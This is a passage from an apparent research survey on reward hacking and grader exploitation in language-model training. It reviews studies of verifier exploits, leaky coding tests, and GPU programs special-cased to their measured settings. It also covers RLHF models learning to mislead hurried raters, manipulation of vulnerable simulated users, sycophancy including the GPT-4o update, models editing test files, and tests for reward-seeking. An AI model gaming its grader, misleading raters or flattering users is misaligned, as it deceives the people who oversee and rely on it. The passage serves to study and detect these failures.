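Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy received its reward from the original verifier and the other from the version that renames the objects. Everything else was the same, and the maximum reward was 10.

They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout. For the copy trained on the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original verifier's score kept rising while the other score stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with renaming, the two scores stayed close.

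This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models, because only the verifier differed. The experiment had one run with each verifier, using one fairly small model and one type of puzzle, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The result resembles the robot experiment in which putting the unnamed objects back before scoring removed the wrong-drawer exploit. In both cases, a scoring change that exposed the exploit in finished attempts also worked when used in the training reward.

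### Why renaming works and new puzzles would not

Isomorphic perturbation testing is an invariance test because it changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score stays the same. It renames the objects after the model has answered, which changes what the verifier checks but keeps the answer fixed. An ordinary invariance test would instead give the model a new puzzle and score its new answer with the old verifier, so a model that lists names would pass by listing the new ones.

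Renaming is also an unusually decisive test, because the red-car rule must logically still work afterwards, while a list of the old names must fail. If the odds were 6 to 1 in favour of a genuine rule over a list of names, one test would settle the question either way. The second cameras and second graders in the earlier examples could only shift the odds.

However, a pass rules out only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in enough detail to fit no other train in the puzzle, then join the descriptions with "or". This answer would survive any renaming, yet it would no more state a general rule than a list of names does. Designers could catch it by applying the same answer to additional trains that follow the intended rule, but again only if the model couldn't revise its answer after seeing them.

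The method's main limit is that someone must know which changes a genuine answer should survive. This is easy in the train puzzles, because the names are arbitrary. But if the task is to pick out the French cities from a list, renaming Paris would make a correct answer fail. For an essay or a business plan, it is hard to think of any substantial change that a good answer would certainly survive.

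*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the verifier. It adapts metamorphic testing, which researchers normally use on models, by rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning, for example from 1/2 to 0.5. A verifier that rejects the rewritten answer has made a mistake, and no human or stronger model has to confirm it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of such rewrites.

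But these are correct answers that the verifier rejects, whereas a channel exploit is a wrong answer that it accepts. To look for exploits, a tester needs answers that are known to be wrong.

### Testing the verifier before training

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated such answers by fuzzing, a standard way of finding software bugs by feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs. Ray wrote pairs of verifiers for three kinds of task. One verifier in each pair contained typical mistakes, such as taking the first number in a response as the answer, and the other was stricter. Ray ran each generated answer through both.

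| Task | Wrong answers accepted by the buggy verifier | Wrong answers accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 83% | 0% |
| Requests to software tools | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and designed the strict verifiers to avoid them, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real verifiers fail. The step-by-step repairs to the buggy arithmetic verifier are more useful. It originally accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. A designer who doesn't measure the effect of each change could easily spend time on a check that makes no difference.

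Ray also tried three open-source tools. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on how strict the task is supposed to be. A verifier built on the algebra software SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third tool, jsonschema, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it could not read any of them. A false-positive rate of zero can therefore be meaningless unless the tester also reports how many answers the verifier could read.

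A search given only the buggy arithmetic verifier's reward found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. When Ray repeatedly selected and varied the highest-scoring answer templates, the average reward reached 0.97, although the strict verifier accepted only 15 per cent of the answers. Ray didn't train a language model, and the search used a fixed pool of templates, so a real model might take longer to find the same bugs, or might find different ones.

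Fuzzing helps designers choose the starting probability of an exploit, which was an invented 0.1 in the earlier calculation. It can't establish whether a particular behaviour is an exploit. If two verifiers written in different ways disagree about many answers, and the puzzling behaviour produces answers like those, a channel exploit is more likely than the designers may have assumed. Comparing the verifiers would still miss any gap they share.

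Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) propose stress-testing evaluators as a general approach for both reinforcement learning and language models in the current version of their paper, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, dated January 2026. The original version from July 2025, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, presented six automatic detectors instead. Its figures of 78 per cent precision and 82 per cent recall apply to those detectors, so they aren't evidence that stress tests work. One of the detectors compares the reward with the true objective, which designers can do only if they already have a trustworthy way to measure that objective.

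### When every task has a different gap

Ray's buggy verifiers apply the same faulty code to every answer. Programming tasks often have a different fault. Each task has its own small set of tests, and a wrong program may happen to pass them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how these gaps in the tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and criteria before collecting the data.

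The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, a related project, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 exercises for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used the additional tests. Zhang then used the additional tests to score every model on exercises it had not trained on.

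The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training. On the new exercises, the models trained with the additional tests were only 0.2 points better, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.4 to 0.7. Zhang had decided in advance to count any difference below 1.5 points as small. So the weak original tests made the models look better than they were, but training on them did little measurable damage.

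The models also did not get better at exploiting the weak tests. About 15 per cent of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, both early and late in training. In the most persistent case, the model found 55 different wrong programs that passed the weak tests, so it had not settled on one trick. Untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models for 800 steps each and again found no increase in exploitation, although one of these longer experiments was too weak to rule it out.

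In the train puzzles, by contrast, the gap between the two scores kept widening. One likely reason for the difference is that listing the names works on every puzzle, while a wrong program that passes one exercise's three tests doesn't help with the next exercise. That would fit the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, in which wrong answers spread more when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, and OLMo-3 had five times as many parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing an exploit across tasks.

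Zhang's results also show why the choice of verifier matters when designers move to new tasks. In a check before training, the original tests for 47 of the 128 new MBPP exercises accepted wrong programs. If Zhang had scored the new exercises with those tests, part of the inflation would probably have remained. The additional tests removed the inflation because they changed the reward channel.

The additional tests were not a perfect check. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had earned a reward and then failed these tests, and estimated that only 48 per cent were wrong, with a 95 per cent interval from 36 to 61. In the other cases, the tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, or had a similar fault. A designer who treated every such failure as proof of an exploit would have been mistaken about half the time. Examining the programs takes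 longer, but Zhang's estimate fell from 69 to 48 per cent as the examination became more careful.

Finding the worst gaps in the tests takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This measure predicted which exercises would reward failing programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the false positives.

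### Programs fitted to the test settings

New test cases work only if nobody has already fitted the answer to them. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied this by having Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each try to speed up graphics-processor programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, a model proposed a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored better on a few test settings, such as particular grid sizes. The search didn't change the models. Gallego then ran the final program once on a setting the search had not used.

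The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5 per cent faster on the measured settings. Of these, 16 failed to show the same minimum gain on the new one. Gallego examined why:

| Reason | Programs |
|---|---|
| A fast method for the measured settings and a slow one for the rest | 9 |
| Wrong results on settings that the search never ran | 2 |
| A method that suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 |
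| A real improvement, but the hardware was already at its limit | 2 |

In one task, a quantity called the degree was 2 in every measured setting. Opus wrote a special method for degree 2, and its program became 8.1 times as fast as the original. In the new setting, where the degree was 3, the program was 10 per cent slower than the original. The instructions had prohibited fixing such values in advance, and Opus complied by having the program read the degree when it ran and check whether it was 2.

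Reading the code wouldn't reveal every such case. Another Opus program contained no special branch, but it ran at twice the original speed on the measured settings and at a third of the original speed on the new one. It used a routine that was fast when called three times and very slow when called fifteen times, as the new setting required.

Changing the environment worked well as a test in these cases because the gains depended on particular settings and the programs couldn't change before they ran in a new one. If the models had received scores from the new setting during the search, they could have fitted their programs to it too.

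In a similar case, the descriptions of three tasks accidentally disclosed the setting reserved for the final test. Gemini's program for one of them contained a special branch for that setting, ran 15.7 times as fast as the original on the final test, and counted as a success. Gallego repeated the three tasks with and without the disclosure. All four special branches that had depended on the disclosure disappeared when it was removed. In one of these cases, GPT-5.5's program was 2.3 times as fast as the original on the final test with the disclosure and 0.7 times as fast without it. The overall share of programs that passed stayed the same, so the disclosure mattered only for some tasks.

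Gallego also gives a bound on how far a score can be trusted after a search has used it. Suppose there are $N$ independently drawn test settings, scores span a range $B$, and the search receives $k$ bits of feedback. Then, except with probability $\beta$, the measured score exceeds the true average by at most

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With three settings, ten rounds and one bit of feedback per round, $r$ is $1.33B$ for a 5 per cent chance of error. This is larger than the range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing $r$ to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. The models in the experiment received detailed speeds instead of single bits, which raises the number of settings required to about 67,000. These are worst-case figures, and most of the programs in the experiment did carry over to the new setting. But they show why a score on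 one unused setting can be more informative than a high score on the settings that guided the search.

A model can sometimes anticipate the final test setting even when it is kept secret. One model prepared for a 256-bit hash without being told about it, since 256 bits is a standard size. The final tests on two physics simulations were harder to anticipate because they used grids 192 and 1,536 points wide, which are not powers of two. GPT-5.5 had written special methods for widths that are powers of two, such as 256, 1,024 and 2,048.

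## Human raters and user feedback as the shared component

No program can verify an essay, a piece of medical advice or one side of a quarrel, so developers rely heavily on people to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model gets its reward from a reward model that predicts people's judgments, as the hovering robot hand did.

A paid rater has a few minutes per answer, often knows less than an expert, and sees only what appears on the screen. These limits stay much the same when new prompts change the topic. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement, then applies both to answers that nobody looks at.

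Developers may not know how reliable their raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures for agreement between raters in their method sections. Even if raters agreed closely, they could still be making the same mistakes.

### What raters approved and what was correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's output before and after this kind of training. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so few people could have read all of one. In the other task, ten students had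 ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

The training used cheaper substitutes for human raters. For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programming tasks, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the raters themselves.

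The raters judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval did:

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | False positives on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
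| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

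These false positive rates limit how strongly a rater's approval can support the claim that an answer is correct. Suppose the odds are 6 to 1 that an answer is correct, and that raters approve every correct answer. If they also approve 41 per cent of incorrect answers, an approval raises the odds to about 15 to 1. If they approve 65 per cent of incorrect answers, it raises the odds only to about 9 to 1.

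The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the programs had become harder to read and better at passing the tests that people write. In one case, the trained model's wrong program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

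As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause.

### A dispute over the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) examined the study's code and found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of these extracts were too short to answer the question. Because the model often couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, there was little for the model to learn except persuasion. When the researchers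 reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so missing text can't fully explain the original result.

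Wen and colleagues reply in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long article. Their point about hurried raters is reasonable, but they don't explain why a developer would withhold the passage from the model that has to answer.

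The critics reran only the general reward model's experiment and did not repeat the human study. They found shortened inputs in the programming task too, in roughly a third of cases, but would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but better evidence that exploits that work on reward models also work on people. The raters had the passages, which the reward models lacked, but were still a poor check because they had too little time to use them. They accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained.

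Later experiments found similar patterns with other kinds of feedback. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators rated perfect to more than 80 per cent, while misleading language also increased. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when as few as 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users, manipulate them and behave well with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on a few dozen typical users would probably see nothing wrong.

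### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

The new model's scores on stored test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy,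 and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the contribution of the ratings is unknown.

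The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These captured much the same kind of approval that the model had trained on, so the test was not an independent check on that reward. In effect, OpenAI ran an invariance test that changed the people and conversations but kept the same channel. If users enjoy flattery, a flattering model should pass at least as easily as a balanced one.

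The stored tests are harder to classify. A mathematics score doesn't depend on whether users feel flattered, so it was independent of the thumbs ratings, but it also didn't measure flattery. OpenAI doesn't explain how it scored chat and personality, and those scores may have drawn on preferences similar to those behind the thumbs ratings. The expert testers were people too, but they judged the model against OpenAI's written behaviour specification, which discourages sycophancy. Their vague unease was the most useful evidence available before release.

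### What a partial view leaves undetermined

A rater with plenty of time may still see too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. If an installation fails and the log is empty, the rater may assume that the assistant never tried, which seems better than a failure. Hiding the error then earns a higher score than showing it.

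In their model, the rater sees an observation $o$, such as the log, and has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of events $s$ produced it. If $G(s)$ is the true total reward of those events, the rater compares logs by the average

$$(\mathbf B G)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Standard RLHF treats this average as the true total. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policies look worse to the rater, then it either makes raters overestimate its work more than an optimal policy would, sacrifices real value to reassure them (for example, by filling the log with details nobody wants), or does both.

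They also ask what a developer could learn who knew the rater's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. The feedback fits any alternative total $\tilde G$ of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf B G' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. (It must also be a change that some reward function on states could produce.) Suppose a log shows a successful installation but not whether the assistant had switched off error messages. With some invented numbers, these two sets of values produce identical feedback:

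| What happened | Rater's belief | True values | Alternative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, error messages on | 80% | 5 | 0 |
| Installed, error messages off | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Average that guides the rater | | 4 | 4 |

Under the alternative values, switching off error messages is the assistant's best action. More comparisons can't rule those values out, and neither can installing other packages if the log still omits the same information. More raters help only if they hold different beliefs about what the log omits and the developer knows how those beliefs differ. Showing whether the messages were on would settle the matter.

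Some partial views leave no such ambiguity. In one of the paper's two installation examples, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also tested four simulated cases. They found the best policy in three by modelling the rater's limited view, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of these successes to luck, and all three relied on knowing what the rater believed.

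### When preference training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy can arise even when raters see the whole answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. They use the same model of training as the drawer experiments, in which each output becomes more or less common according to its score. If a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share $p$ of its answers, light training changes that share by about

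$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

The last two terms are the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the training, whereas earlier it was the size of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 1 and agreement scores 0.5 higher, a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time will agree about 10 percentage points more often after training. For a model that agrees 2 per cent of the time, the rate will increase by only about one point, because there is little agreement to reinforce.

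The difference in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, it favours agreement when the average of these log-odds is above zero. The average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2 per cent do in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −3.89 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and light training would reduce sycophancy.

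One experiment tested how often real reward models favour agreement by comparing 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests something false. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the highest-scoring answer was picked from several samples, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those questions and fell on the rest. These reward models therefore favour correction on most questions, but a model trained on them still learns to agree with many of users' mistakes.

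Raters may prefer agreement because they share the user's mistake, or because a supportive answer seems nicer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person always shares the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Independent raters should reduce the bias from shared mistakes, though the paper doesn't test this, and they may still like a supportive tone.

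### More time, better tools and other raters

Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so we can't tell from their study how much a few more minutes would have helped. But the correct answers to their reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People who aren't rushed can evidently judge these questions well, at least in groups, and would probably have caught many of the errors. More time is less likely to help when the evidence is missing, as with the installation log.

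True answers are the most informative addition. Wen and colleagues detected the 24-point rise in false positives only because they could compare the raters' verdicts with the true answers. The sample can be small, but someone has to label it, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) predicts that expert labels will become harder to collect as AI improves.

Tools help if they check something that training has not already targeted. The students could run code, but they mostly wrote simple tests, the kind the model had trained on. The benchmark's full set of about 34 tests per problem exposed flaws in programs that the students had approved. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance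 on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

AI assistants for raters have a mixed record. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, assistance stopped helping once raters had improved with practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help judges who have already seen the output of an AI that is usually right. Asking people to answer before they see the model's answer might work better, since a similar rule nearly eliminated false approvals in Zhou's experiment with a language-model judge. Answering first would suit a reading question better than an essay.

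### Ratings given after the outcome

A developer can also collect ratings after the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with two shopping assistants. One had trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the buyer's needs. A language model supplied the training ratings, but 200 people took part in the final test. Each rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the item was what they needed.

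| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is an unusually clean perturbation of the channel because the conversations, choices and raters stayed the same, and only the raters' knowledge changed. The assistants were indistinguishable by their immediate ratings, but the later ratings revealed which one had learned to make products sound better than they were. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when neither did.

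The method works because the assistant's sales talk can't change a television's resolution. It needs an outcome that arrives soon enough and the user can recognise. Bad advice about a career or a marriage may take years to show, and the user may never learn what would have happened otherwise. After its first review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help more with advice that users come to regret than with flattery they continue to enjoy. On a standard test of sycophancy, training on later ratings reduced the share of sycophantic answers only from 68.5 to 66.7 per cent.

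### Biases that better information would not remove

Giving raters time, tools and information about outcomes corrects their mistaken beliefs but may not change which answers they like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

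Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. In a separate test, a simulated user pushed back on factual questions. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement kept 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions. Participants in the discussions were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, rating it 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the other, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. They may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

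People want agreement only up to a point. Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version, which ended with 8.7 per cent of its factual answers correct, did not get significantly better ratings than the uninstructed one. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings of response quality fell once the validation became plainly sycophantic. A new panel of raters might therefore catch blatant flattery but would probably still reward milder flattery.

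Testers can look for the milder kind of this behaviour without asking anyone which answers they prefer. Naveed and Fain gave each version 1,591 pairs of stories in which the two sides of the same quarrel asked whether they were in the wrong. The most sycophantic version told both sides they were not in the wrong in 62.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 24.6 per cent for the uninstructed version and 19.4 per cent for the accuracy-first version. Like renaming the trains in a logic puzzle, changing who tells the story shouldn't affect a sound verdict, so nobody has to approve the answers. But the test catches only bias that depends on who is speaking, so a model that always sided with the same party because its raters always had would pass.

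## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

A chatbot that gives the same verdict whichever side of a quarrel tells the story may have learned to judge fairly, or it may give fair verdicts because it has learned that its grader rewards them. Changing which side tells the story can't distinguish these possibilities, because the verdicts would be fair in both cases. The two possibilities would lead to different verdicts only if the chatbot came to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

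*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a test based on this difference. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release.

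### Why both kinds of model behave alike

Suppose the developers want the action $d(x)$ in a situation $x$, while the model believes the grader rewards the action $g(x)$. An intent-aligned model, which does what its developers want, takes $d(x)$, while a reward-seeker takes $g(x)$. If the grader rewards what the developers want, and both models understand this, then $d(x) = g(x)$. Both models then take the same action and earn the same reward, so the training reward does not favour either.

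New situations don't help if what the grader rewards still matches what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which they would help. Designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin separates those two aims, so an ordinary change of environment would expose the mistake. But moving objects doesn't separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want, because a good grader rewards what they want wherever the objects are.

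Rescoring the model's recorded answers is no better. A second grader would approve the good ones, and rightly, since nothing is wrong with them.

The two models do behave differently where the grader makes mistakes. A reward-seeker that notices a mistake will exploit it and get more reward than an intent-aligned model, so training pushes towards reward-seeking. Testers could look for reward-seeking there, but they would need to find a mistake that the model also knows about. It is easier to give the model a false belief about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

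### Why a sentence in the prompt is not enough

The simplest way to change a model's beliefs about its grader would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A copy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved late in training answered 4.

Models can also recognise this kind of set-up as a test. In other transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model followed the users' wishes because it expected graders to reward that, and another treated the stated preference as a trap. A reward-seeker that suspects a test for reward-seeking will behave like an intent-aligned model, so a good result is weak evidence that a model is intent-aligned.

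Reading a model's reasoning can also miss cases where the model targets the grader. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model targeted the grader without any stated reasoning about graders.

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning. The model trains on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true, and then tends to act as though it believed the claim. The prompt doesn't have to mention a grader, so the model has less reason to suspect a test.

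### How the grader gap works

The first experiments concerned three choices of coding style, where no right answer could complicate the results. The choices were whether to build a Python list with an explicit loop or a comprehension (a more compact expression), whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop as soon as one occurs.

The researchers invented preferences for four authorities, meaning parties whose wishes might guide a model: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They expected EU law to matter least to a model writing code, so it served as a control. One of the EU law documents was a training manual for a fictional rule requiring explicit loops in aviation software. Each combination of authority and preference had about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens. The documents described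 only what the authority wanted and never showed a model complying, because the model being studied might have imitated that behaviour.

Instilling one belief at a time did not work. In early trials, the team trained models to please a known authority, then gave each model documents about a single authority's preference. The models changed their style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

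Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model whose only goal is to serve its users might reasonably infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. If it then adopts the grader's style, it looks like a reward-seeker even though it isn't one.

The solution was to set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and that another authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs that contain $f$, then

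$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the other authority. Comparing two copies also cancels any general effect of training on material about comprehensions, because both copies get the same amount. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring both authorities, giving them equal weight, or failing to recall the documents while writing code.

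A feature that is already very common or very rare has little room to move, so the team also reports the gap in log-odds. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares for the first and second copies, this version of the gap is

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

### Models whose aims were known

To check that the gap measures what it should, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the authority it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing copy, for instance, had a gap of 81 points when the documents described a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users'.

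The results were less clear-cut on three longer sets of tasks, where the copy that should have pleased users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the training moved it towards the users without quite reversing this. Changes in the gap therefore seem more trustworthy than its absolute size. One authority's documents may also be more believable than another's, which would distort every gap but wouldn't explain why one version of a model has a larger gap than another.

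A second check used models that the team had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, with unit tests as the verifier. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. On short Python tasks, their preference for comprehensions or loops gave these gaps:

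| Model | Average grader gap | Gap against users only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points | 29 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, reward hacker | 86 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5, reward hacker | 15 points | 7 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files. Training on one kind of cheating apparently made the models more responsive to the grader on a harmless question of style. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed its training more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did, which fits the larger change in gpt-oss-120b.

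The documents are about OpenAI's graders and leadership, so they fit Kimi K2.5 poorly, which may partly explain its low figures. Even so, no single cut-off could separate models that cheat from models that don't, because the Kimi model that edits test files has a gap less than half as large as that of the original gpt-oss-120b.

### A growing gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the released o3. The team fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

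On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the documents set against it. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed much less. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the team's forum post, points out that the gap would grow for every pair if a model had only become more obedient to whatever authority its documents described.

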